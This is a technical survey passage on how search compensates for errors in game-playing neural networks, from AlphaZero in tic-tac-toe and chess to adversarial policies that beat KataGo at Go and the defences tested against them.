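Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, and a computer can work out the right result for each. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, trained AlphaZero on it for half a million games and then had it play 1,000 matches against a perfect opponent. With search, the program soon played perfectly, meaning it never lost. Without search, it did considerably worse, so the network alone had not learned to play perfectly, even after all that training.

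The raw network sampled its moves from its output probabilities instead of always playing the most probable move, so part of the drop in performance may come from the sampling.

The value network also made errors, the largest of them in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some of these positions it confidently predicted a loss although the player to move could win, while the policy network often chose the winning move. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). AlphaZero's loss function does not require the two networks to agree. The search hides the disagreement because it averages many evaluations and can reach the end of a short game.

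Their remedy, VISA-VIS, makes two changes to training:

- Value-informed selection (VIS) sometimes ignores the search when choosing a move in a training game. It uses the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move, and picks a move at random with better-rated moves more likely.
- Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA) takes each training position, produces rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions of it, and adds the version whose estimated value differs most from the original's. The correct values are the same in all of them, apart from a change of sign when the colours swap, so a difference must be an error.

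In tic-tac-toe, the new raw network played much better than the old one, though still not perfectly. The squared value error was above 3 (the maximum is 4) in 0.6% of positions, about a seventh of the old network's share. The average error in poorly covered positions fell from 1.44 to 0.64. One likely reason is that VIS leads training games into positions that the search would have avoided, and the search then provides answers for them. This would fit the argument that missing refutations weaken the raw network.

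To find positions in larger games that AlphaZero's value network badly misjudged, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero always play the move it rated worst. In 100,000 games of each kind, they found 10,241 such endgame positions in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. VISA-VIS reduced the average error in these positions from 2.63 to 1.20 in tic-tac-toe and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four. The comparison favours VISA-VIS because the positions were selected for the old networks' errors, and a fresh AlphaZero network might also have done better on some of them.

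Misalignment also fell, by 76% in the first game and 56.5% in the second, but the measure is imperfect. It compares the program's usual move probabilities with probabilities calculated from the value network, which are spread fairly evenly across the moves even when the values are right. In a position with one winning move and eight losing ones, a flawless value network gives the winning move a probability of only 48%. A program with that network that always plays the winning move therefore has a misalignment of 0.73, even though its moves and values are both correct.

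### Chess from a single pass

Chess networks can play very well without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, which searches with a refined form of minimax. Their agent runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation. It was rated 2,895 against humans in online blitz but only 2,299 in a tournament of engines, as Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

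Ratings depend on the pool of players, and online ratings run well above those from classical tournaments, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure how much worse the agent does against opponents that search. Part of the difference may still arise because engines exploit weaknesses that humans miss.

Miłosz and his co-authors started from a stronger network, trained by the open-source project Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) to reproduce the visit shares of an AlphaZero-style search. Its rating without search was 2,374. They argued that imitating a search is the wrong preparation for playing without one, for two reasons:

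- The target is wrong. Visit shares are only a rough guide to which move wins most often when no search follows. A sacrifice that needs ten exact moves afterwards may be right for a search and too risky for a network that will miss one of them.
- The positions are wrong. They come from games played with search, and the network by itself reaches different ones. This is the covariate shift of imitation learning.

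To remove both mismatches, they let the network play against itself without any search and trained it further for about 2,000 steps. The program compares the player's estimated chances before and after each move. If the estimate was 0.55 before the move and the opponent's estimate is 0.40 after it, the player's chances have risen to 0.60, and training makes that move slightly more likely. A penalty discourages the network from dropping any move that the original network rated as promising. Without such a penalty, self-play reduced the network's opening play to a single line that carried 99.9% of the probability.

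Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on forced mates in four moves from 77% to 81%. Playing strength rose by only about 12 Elo points. A variant that sampled moves differently gained 17 points, and in 1,000 games against the original network it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues warn that this variant was the best of many configurations, so luck probably inflated its result. If the two mismatches caused most of the gap between network and search, removing them should have helped more, although 2,000 small steps may have been too few to tell.

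They also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. It had by far the best puzzle accuracy, 96.8% on puzzles it had not seen, but it lost 258 Elo points and scored only 22% against the original. A test on selected positions can therefore miss a large loss of strength in actual play. They attribute the loss to training on positions that don't come from the network's own games. Another possible reason is that puzzles always contain a strong move to find, so a network trained only on them may attempt tactics in quiet positions that have none.

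The results on forced mates give some idea of how far ahead the original network could "see" without a search:

| Length of the forced mate | Solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75% |

A network solves a mate only if all its moves are correct, so longer mates give it more chances to fail. To allow for this, the last column estimates first-move accuracy by dividing each result by the one above it, since a mate in five becomes a mate in four after the first move. This assumes that the positions left after the first move are about as hard as the shorter puzzles. First-move accuracy still falls steadily as the mates get longer. The network could hardly find three quarters of these first moves if it had learned nothing about future moves, but it is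 much less reliable than a search, which can follow a forced line to the mate.

In 71% of the positions where the network chose the wrong move, the correct move was its second choice. Studies of such networks' internals also find winning moves that ranked first until the last layers. A search would easily correct many of these errors, because it soon tries a second choice that has a high probability. Fine-tuning corrected about 41% of the errors where the correct move already had a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where it was below 0.05. Moves with such low probabilities are also harder for a search to find.

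### Positions removed from the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a network on positions deliberately kept out of its training. The network was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, with about 270 million parameters. It learned from 525 million positions from online games. For each position, Stockfish had spent 50 milliseconds evaluating every legal move, and the network learned to predict the move with the best score. It received no list of legal moves, so it could choose illegal ones.

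The researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted. Some contained more pieces of one kind than a player starts with, such as three white queens. Others had two bishops of the same colour on squares of the same shade. The training data therefore still included many queens and bishops, but never in these combinations.

The test sets had about 1,000 positions each. Some came from the removed material, while others were further from normal chess. One set used Chess960, a popular variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, with a few restrictions. Another, called "all starting positions", dropped those restrictions. An artificial set gave White 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king. Mészáros and colleagues judged the moves by comparing them with those of a newer Stockfish that searched to a depth of 20.

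| Test set | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top 3 | Among its top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Familiar game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Same-shade bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
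| All starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

The network made only legal moves in almost every set. All of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their own king. It made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pin. It could evidently apply what it had learned about how each piece moves to new combinations.

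Move quality is harder to judge. The puzzles are the fairest test because each has a single good move, and a third queen by itself evidently did little harm there. Accuracy fell by less than three points, which is within the sampling error for sets of 1,000 puzzles. Accuracy on whole solutions, which average more than three moves, fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

The puzzles are also the only unfamiliar set with a result for the search. Stockfish at depth 20 found the first move in 99.2% of them, 31.5 points more than the network. This is unsurprising, because Lichess, which publishes the puzzles, uses Stockfish to help produce them. On familiar puzzles, Stockfish's lead could be at most 29.5 points, if it solved every one. Lost correction predicts a wider gap in unfamiliar positions, but for any realistic search score on the familiar puzzles, the gap widened by only a few points.

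Agreement with Stockfish was much lower, at about 30%, in the sets with extra pieces or same-shade bishops. A side with three queens may have a dozen ways to win, but Stockfish ranks them by details such as the speed of the mate, and any winning move other than its top choice counts as wrong. Mészáros and colleagues argue that late positions generally have fewer good moves, which would make agreement easier. That is plausible for a close endgame, but less so when one side has several queens.

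Comparing two searches with each other would help show how much of the network's disagreement reflects weak play. Mészáros and colleagues did this for familiar game positions, where Stockfish at depth 20 agreed with the original training answers in only 63% of a sample of 100. The network agreed in 56%, so most of its disagreement there need not reflect weak play. They give no such figure for the extra-piece and bishop sets. The network's 30% agreement on those sets would indicate a real loss of skill if two searches agreed in 60% of the positions, but almost none if they agreed in 35%. Measuring how much each move reduces the chance of winning would be better still.

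The top-10 column also has problems. Stockfish can list ten moves only in positions with at least ten legal moves, which excluded nearly half of the positions in these two sets. In the starting positions, both players usually choose from about 12 moves because they rarely advance a pawn by just one square. A random choice among 12 moves would be in the top ten 83% of the time, so 88.8% is only slightly better than chance.

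In 72% of the 959 Chess960 starting positions, the network played d4 or c4, both standard opening moves in normal chess. Stockfish played them in only 28%, and its choices varied much more with the arrangement of the pieces. If the network had played each move just as often but ignored the arrangement, it would have agreed with Stockfish in about 12% of positions by chance. It agreed in 22.7%. The network therefore relied heavily on opening patterns from normal chess but adapted them somewhat to the arrangement.

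In the positions with the knights and rooks, the network matched Stockfish's top choices no more often than random legal moves would. A typical position in this set allows perhaps 70 legal moves, so a random one would match Stockfish's first choice 1 or 2% of the time and be among its top ten about 14% of the time. White has so many ways to win in these positions that a random move may be good enough.

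### Whole games under changed conditions

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish (levels 0 to 4). In standard chess it came third of six players and scored 61%. In Chess960 it came fifth and scored 36%, although Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Its opponents used search in both games, so its decline against them is some evidence that the network suffers without search to correct it. This is better evidence than the agreement figures because tournament scores depend only on game results.

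The decline nearly disappears in the network's online ratings, which were 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on memorised openings and patterns, so Chess960 makes both sides play worse. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they come from 100 games in each of two separate rating pools, and the network faced much stronger opponents in Chess960, with an average rating of 2,041 compared with 1,572 in standard chess.

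The online games revealed another weakness of playing without search. The network receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. It drew 41% of its fast standard games. This weakness is unrelated to unfamiliar positions, and a record of earlier positions could prevent it.

The last variant, Horde, gives White 36 pawns and no king. White must checkmate as usual, while Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but came last in its tournament, with a score of 15%. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. It may have done better as Black because Black's pieces start in their normal places.

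The network's results in Horde don't show that it lost an ability its teacher had, because the ordinary Stockfish that produced its training data can't play Horde either. The network also received no information that the goal had changed, while its opponents were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which is programmed with the variant's rules. A search can use new rules as soon as someone programs them in. That is a real advantage over a trained network, but it comes from having more information, and it would exist even if the network had learned everything its teacher could do under the old rules.

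### Adding a search in unfamiliar territory

Adding a search might help a network that fails outside its training data. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *INT* with computer-generated theorems about inequalities. They trained networks to imitate correct proofs of 3, 5 or 7 steps, then tested each one on all three lengths. The search was an MCTS with 200 simulations. It chose among 18 axioms, the basic rules the proofs start from, and the network filled in the details of each step.

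| Length of the proofs tested | Trained on 3 steps | Trained on 5 steps | Trained on 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 92% → 98% | 91% → 97% | 81% → 96% |
| 5 steps | 50% → 64% | 80% → 92% | 70% → 92% |
| 7 steps | 25% → 40% | 64% → 78% | 58% → 81% |

Each entry gives the share of theorems proved without and with search. Search helped in every case, including on proofs longer than any in training. But the network trained on the shortest proofs failed more often as proofs grew longer, and search fixed a smaller share of those failures. It fixed three quarters of them for 3-step proofs, 28% for 5-step proofs and 20% for 7-step proofs.

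Longer proofs are also harder, so a fairer comparison keeps the test the same and changes the training. On 7-step theorems, search added 23 points for the network trained on 7 steps and 15 for the one trained on 3. On 3-step theorems, it added 6 points for the network trained on 3 steps and 15 for the one trained on 7. In this experiment, search made up for unfamiliarity when the new problems were easy, but much less when they were hard.

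These networks learned to imitate finished proofs, not a search, so the experiment can't show what distillation preserves. Theorem proving also suits search unusually well because a proof checker confirms every success. A bad estimate can slow the search but can't make it accept a false proof.

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, found a case in which AlphaZero's search could not overcome the network's mistakes. Their agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid with two walls, each with a gap at one end. After training, they moved the gaps. The search had a correct model of the new maze but still used policy and value networks trained on the old one.

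When both gaps had moved to the opposite ends, standard AlphaZero hardly ever reached the goal, even with a larger search. The value network still gave high values to the squares near the old gap. In the simulations, the agent walked there, bumped into the wall and stayed in place, with no penalty. Each bump only delays the expected reward, which lowers its value by 5%, so halving the misleading estimate takes about 14 bumps in a row. As a result, most of the search repeated this loop.

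Tamassia and Böhmer fixed the problem with three small changes to the search, without retraining. They prevented loops by removing any move that led back to a square already visited on the same path, kept the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and set the exploration bonus to zero so that the search went deeper. The agent then solved the inverted mazes with a small search. Preventing loops mattered most, and without it the success rate fell to almost zero.

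The raw network was not tested, but the result is predictable. Its only input was the agent's coordinates, so it could not detect that the walls had changed. If the agent always took the network's top-ranked move, it would keep hitting the same wall forever. Search in its standard form still failed, even though it had the information needed to correct this.

### When search makes a good player worse

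Adding a search can even make an agent play worse. In *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021), Hallak, Dalal and colleagues added a search with an exact simulator of the game to agents that already played Atari video games at a superhuman level. The agents had learned to estimate the value of each action and had been trained without a search. Many scores fell, in some games to the level of random play, and the drop was particularly severe when the search looked only one step ahead.

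In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling. In one example, the ball was coming down on the left, and the agent without search correctly chose to move left. A one-step search compared the network's value estimates for the situations that each action led to. Moving left led to a familiar situation, to which the network gave a realistic, low value. The other actions led to situations that the trained agent almost never got into, and the network overestimated their values, so the search moved right. Across whole games, the agent and its one-step search chose the same action in only 18% of situations in Breakout and 2% in another game, Frostbite.

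This is the selection effect from the theory of noisy evaluations, with an added twist. The errors are larger for actions that the agent rarely takes, so the maximum over those actions is more inflated than the value of the agent's usual choice. Hallak and colleagues calculated the difference. Let A be the number of actions and d the depth of the search, and let σₒ and σₑ be the typical size of the errors after the usual action and after any other. The excess is approximately

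√(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

With four actions, a depth of 2, and errors of 1 after the usual action and 2 after the others, this comes to about 2.5. Another action would then have to look more than 2.5 points better before the search should choose it.

The correction subtracts this amount, reduced slightly for the delay, from the value of every action except the agent's usual one. To estimate the errors, the program checks how much each value changes when it looks one step further ahead. With the correction, scores rose as the search went deeper, and in several games they were more than double the original agent's. The formula assumes that the errors are random and average zero. If the network overrates a whole class of situations, the values may not change when the program looks one step further ahead, and the correction will be too small.

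AlphaZero is less prone to this problem because its search averages evaluations, its policy network directs most simulations to plausible moves, and its value network was trained on games played with search. But in positions absent from those games, its value estimates can be as unreliable as the ones that misled the Atari agents.

### Mistakes that remain with the search on

Researchers can identify the errors that the search corrects by turning it off, but to find the causes of errors that remain with the search on, they have to change the training.

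*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) did this in Chomp. Two players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board, which removes that square and everything below and to the right of it. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. An exact solver can identify the winning moves, but they follow no obvious visual pattern. On a 10 × 11 board, standard AlphaZero chose a winning move only 47% of the time when one existed, and its first move was wrong in all 60 test games.

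Kong and his co-authors then added the solver's answers as an extra training target, without changing the network's design or the search procedure. All moves in the 60 games were now correct, and accuracy in 35 positions reached by random play rose from 40% to 83%. The network could therefore represent the right moves, but the usual training had failed to teach them. This is what we would expect if the failure were inherited, although the original mistake could also have started in the network.

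In Connect Four, the standard program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games, but on only 33 of 56 positions (59%) reached by random moves. The extra answers raised agreement to 84.9% in its own games and to 43 of 56 (77%) in the random positions, so the benefit seems to have been larger in unfamiliar positions. The sample is small, and because the solver scores quick wins higher than slow ones, some moves counted as mistakes may have been slower wins. Kong and colleagues also give a single figure for each program, without separating the network from the search.

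Grupen had nearly everything needed to test directly how much correction is lost without search in tic-tac-toe. A computer can judge every move in the game, and the number of training visits to a position measures how familiar it is. But he used the visit counts only to analyse the value network's errors, and he measured the raw policy in complete games. The choice of unfamiliar positions would also affect the result. Extra queens barely affected the chess network's puzzle solving, while large numbers of knights reduced its choices to chance, and neither set of positions was designed to find its worst weaknesses. Opponents trained to look for positions that expose KataGo's weaknesses have beaten it even with its search switched on.

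## Opponents trained to find weaknesses

One way to find a program's worst mistakes is to train an opponent solely to beat it and study how that opponent wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo and found two very different winning strategies. KataGo can stop one of them with a little search, but the other still wins most games when KataGo uses ten million visits per move.

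In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more stones and surrounded territory wins.

### How the attacker learns

The attacker is an AlphaZero-style program with its own network. This network starts from random values and is much smaller than KataGo's (6 blocks of layers compared with 40). The attacker plays all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trains only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves would teach it to play like KataGo. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, but it has no access to the network's parameters.

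The attacker uses this access in its search by drawing KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network, whereas an ordinary AlphaZero search treats the opponent as a copy of the program. This models the raw network accurately but underestimates KataGo when KataGo searches. A slower variant runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

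An untrained network would lose nearly every game against full-strength KataGo, so it would struggle to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo, which were available because its developers publish its whole training history. They moved on to stronger versions as the attacker improved. For the second strategy, they also increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

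Training the first strategy took about 20 days of computing on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The second took about 2,223 days, or 14%, although a version trained with about half as much computing was almost as effective.

Both attackers are poor Go players. A novice on the team beat each of them. The second attacker played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have hurt it, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The low rank makes sense because the attacker was trained only to beat KataGo. In a typical game it falls far behind within ten moves and stays behind until its trap closes, so an opponent who sees the trap can keep the lead.

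Because these attackers are otherwise weak at Go, they win only by reaching positions that KataGo misjudges. Wins by an attacker that had become better at Go would reveal nothing about how KataGo handles unfamiliar positions.

### The passing attack

KataGo trained under rules that let a computer score the game automatically once both players have passed. An empty area generally counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. The attacker takes one corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo has surrounded almost everything. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. The automatic count leaves them on the board, so KataGo must capture them to get points for the areas they touch. The raw network passes too early, the attacker also passes, and KataGo loses.

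The attacker won 99.9% of its games against the raw network in this way. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker's small network predicted the final scores almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently hard for a network to judge, but KataGo had not trained on anything like them.

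Passing would be sensible under human custom, but Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo was not following it. They had turned off its optional features for human-style play. They also used the most common of the several rule sets in its training, and the network receives the rules as part of its input.

Even a small search should catch this mistake, because the attacker can end the game by passing on the next move. A simulation that includes both passes gives the search the true score. The results fit this explanation. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15.3%. The attacker could raise it to 87.8% by simulating KataGo's search instead of assuming KataGo did none. Even this version won only 8% of games at 16 visits, and the attack failed from 32 visits on.

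KataGo's win rate thus rose from about 0.1% without search to 92% with 16 visits, a gain of roughly 1,600 Elo points. In ordinary play, 16 visits add about 565. Elo ratings mean less against such a lopsided opponent, but lost correction predicts that the gap between playing with and without search widens in unfamiliar positions, as it does here.

However, this attacker had trained only against the raw network, so any change to KataGo's play might have lowered its win rate. Replacing the network with an older and weaker one, still without search, cut the attacker's win rate to about 22%. Part of the effect of search may therefore come from changing KataGo's moves, whether or not it improves them.

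Much simpler attacks largely avoid this problem. After watching the trained attacker, Wang and colleagues wrote programs that include one that plays random legal moves and another that plays random moves as near to the edge of the board as it can. Neither was trained against an opponent or predicts what its opponent will do. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to both programs when it played without search, but was much harder to beat with 4 visits per move. The strongest network did better, but without search it still lost 45% of its games as Black to the edge program. This is the clearest evidence for lost correction in Go, since a network that had learned from millions of searched games lost to random moves, and a tiny search made such losses much rarer.

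Timbers, Bard and colleagues found in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) that an attacker can do better by training against a program that searches, in their case a copy of AlphaZero. They wanted to measure exploitability, the amount a perfectly adapted opponent could gain against a fixed player. It can't be computed exactly in a game as large as Go, but any trained attacker provides a lower limit. Their attacker also used the opponent's policy in its search, and its training included opponents with increasing amounts of search. According to Wang and colleagues, it won 90% of its games against the raw network and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero played somewhere between the level of a top-300 human and slightly above the best. The passing attack failed at 32 visits because search corrects that particular error, but the same amount of search may not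 protect against other attackers.

### When the policy network misdirects a small search

A search can also fail because the network misdirects it. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues produced many examples by adding one or two "meaningless" stones to positions from real games. They called a stone meaningless if it changed the estimated chance of winning by no more than a pass would, within a margin of 10 percentage points. They checked this with a strong examiner, KataGo with 800 simulations, and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. An attack succeeded if the program played well in the original position but, after the change, chose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

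Their method tries many stones in many positions of a game and stops at the first success. The results for KataGo in 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games were as follows:

| Simulations per move | Games with a successful attack, one stone | Games with a successful attack, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

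With 5 or 10 simulations, the search was if anything easier to fool than the raw network. In one example, Black can kill a large group of white stones, and KataGo finds the move. When two irrelevant stones are added, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead, even with 50 simulations. The extra stones made the policy network's prior for the killing move so small that the search never revealed how good the move was, which can happen under PUCT.

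The percentages give the share of games that contain at least one such position, not how often KataGo errs. With 50 simulations, the two-stone attack ran KataGo on an average of about 90,000 positions per game, so the mistakes are rare. Wang and colleagues add that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, and the added stones appear there as if KataGo had just played a pointless move, which no opponent could force it to do.

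Lan and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity. Much of the damage came from the network's reliance on the last move. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on the raw network fell from 84% to 58%. Some of these failures therefore come from how the network responds to the order of recent moves in its input, rather than from errors in evaluating the position.

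The design also limits what the method can find. The examiner is KataGo with a larger search, so a mistake counts only if the examiner can recognise it with 800 simulations and a hint. Nearly all the examples must therefore be errors that more search would correct. Finding errors that both the network and the full search make requires an attacker that has to win games.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues blocked the passing attack with a fixed rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can't change the outcome. The first attacker then lost every game, while KataGo's ordinary strength hardly changed. They trained a new attacker against this version. After a long period of little progress, the new attacker found a strategy that doesn't involve passing.

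The attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that eventually forms a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. The captured stones are often more than enough to decide the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In a game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

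| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw network) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo plays better than any human from about 128 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on expensive home hardware. The passing rule applied only to the first two rows, but this makes little difference, because the attacker won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits without the rule. Only 50 games were played at ten million visits, so the attacker's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

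Other programs have the same weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong AlphaZero-style programs it had never played before. These rates are low but far above what a beginner should achieve. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from game records and beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help, with each program using 100,000 visits per move. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

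### How much search it takes

The attacker wins less often as KataGo searches more, but Wang and colleagues give three reasons this might not mean KataGo judges the positions better. The attacker predicts KataGo's moves using KataGo's network without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The attacker also has less experience against large searches. Finally, KataGo may form fewer rings when it searches more, even if it is no better at judging them.

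To exclude these explanations, the team took ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in these games, against an older attacker that had trained only with searches of up to 256. They then gave KataGo more visits in the same positions:

| Visits | Positions with a correct move (of 10) |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
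| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The zero in the first row follows from how they chose the positions. The rest of the table shows that search corrects the error in most cases, but may need hundreds of times more visits than in ordinary play. The sample is small, and the expert picked positions with a clear right and wrong move.

The final attacker creates positions that are harder for KataGo. The team took five decisive positions from this attacker's games against KataGo with one million visits, and let KataGo search each position with one billion visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

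The depth of the trap seems to explain much of this. In 25 games that the attacker won against smaller searches, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins against searches of ten million visits. The attacker's training history also fits this explanation. Partway through training, it used a different strategy, which left many single stones open to capture around a large group with few liberties. This strategy consistently beat the raw network but won almost no games against 4,096 visits, because the danger was usually only a move or so away. The attacker began to beat larger searches once it learned to build rings that take longer to capture.

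So lost correction and shared failure may differ only in degree here. KataGo's search corrects the network's mistakes when their consequences appear soon enough for the search to find them. If the consequences come later, the search returns roughly the network's original estimate.

### How a wrong evaluation misleads the search

A simple calculation shows why two or three extra moves matter so much. Suppose the attacker needs three precise moves to capture the ring, and KataGo's policy network gives each of them a prior of 0.1. Suppose also that the value network rates every position before the capture as a sure win for KataGo. All of the attacker's moves then look equally hopeless, so the search has no reason to prefer the dangerous ones and divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Even if it always expects the right replies from KataGo, only about one simulation in 1,000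 reaches the capture. If the trap needs four precise moves, it is one in 10,000. The first simulations that do reach it hardly change an average made up of thousands of confident estimates. (The numbers are invented, and real priors vary a lot.)

The same search produces the network's training targets. KataGo's self-play used at most about 1,500 visits per move, fewer than were used in the searches that failed in all ten positions of the study. If such a position came up in self-play, the search would probably put most of its visits on a losing move, and training would push the policy network towards that move.

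Self-play results are unlikely to correct the value network, because neither side's search favors attacking the ring. If the ring survives, the result seems to confirm the network's mistaken evaluation.

This loop can keep an error going, but it doesn't explain where the error came from. David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. Wu suspects that it counts liberties by adding up partial counts along a chain of stones. This works when the chain has ends, but in a ring the partial counts can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times and a doomed group appears to have plenty. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when the ring is broken and the rest of the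 fight is left unchanged. He gave this explanation, or something close to it, a probability of more than 70%.

Wu estimates that large rings in danger probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a more complicated and correct way of counting would barely have helped the network in training. On this account, the mistake began in the network and passed to the search, which is the opposite direction from inherited failure.

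In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings, which Wu had selected by hand, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The search still provided the targets. Within two months, Wu saw both the policy and the value predictions shift dramatically for many of these positions. If the search had been unable to find better answers, training on more of its answers should not have helped. The main problem was apparently that the positions were missing from the data, which is consistent with the missing-refutation argument. Starting a game with the ring already in place also brings the capture nearer, so that even a modest search can find it and the game result can reflect it.

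### Defending against the attack

The new training seemed to work at first. By May 2023 the original attacker's win rate against the latest raw network had fallen from 100% to 5.9%, and it won none of 400 games when KataGo searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new networks, using another 1,155 V100 GPU-days. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still won by capturing rings, but now built them at the side of the board instead of in a corner.

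In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They trained new attackers against each finished defender, because a defence that stops only earlier attackers is of little use.

They started with KataGo's own defense. The networks from December 2023 and May 2024 had received more than twice as much training on rings as the one from May 2023, and the original attacker no longer beat them, but new ring attacks did. Another attacker found the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring. In it, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to take one back, but it can't, because the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The network's input includes these forbidden moves, so it had the information it needed to avoid the trap.

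For their own defence, they started from the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked. They trained it against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved network, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round the defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds but not a newly trained one.

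In the last defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that can pass information directly between any two points on the board. They trained it from scratch through self-play. It was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computing, but with 32,768 visits it played at the level of the strongest professionals, and it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

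| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, continued from the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
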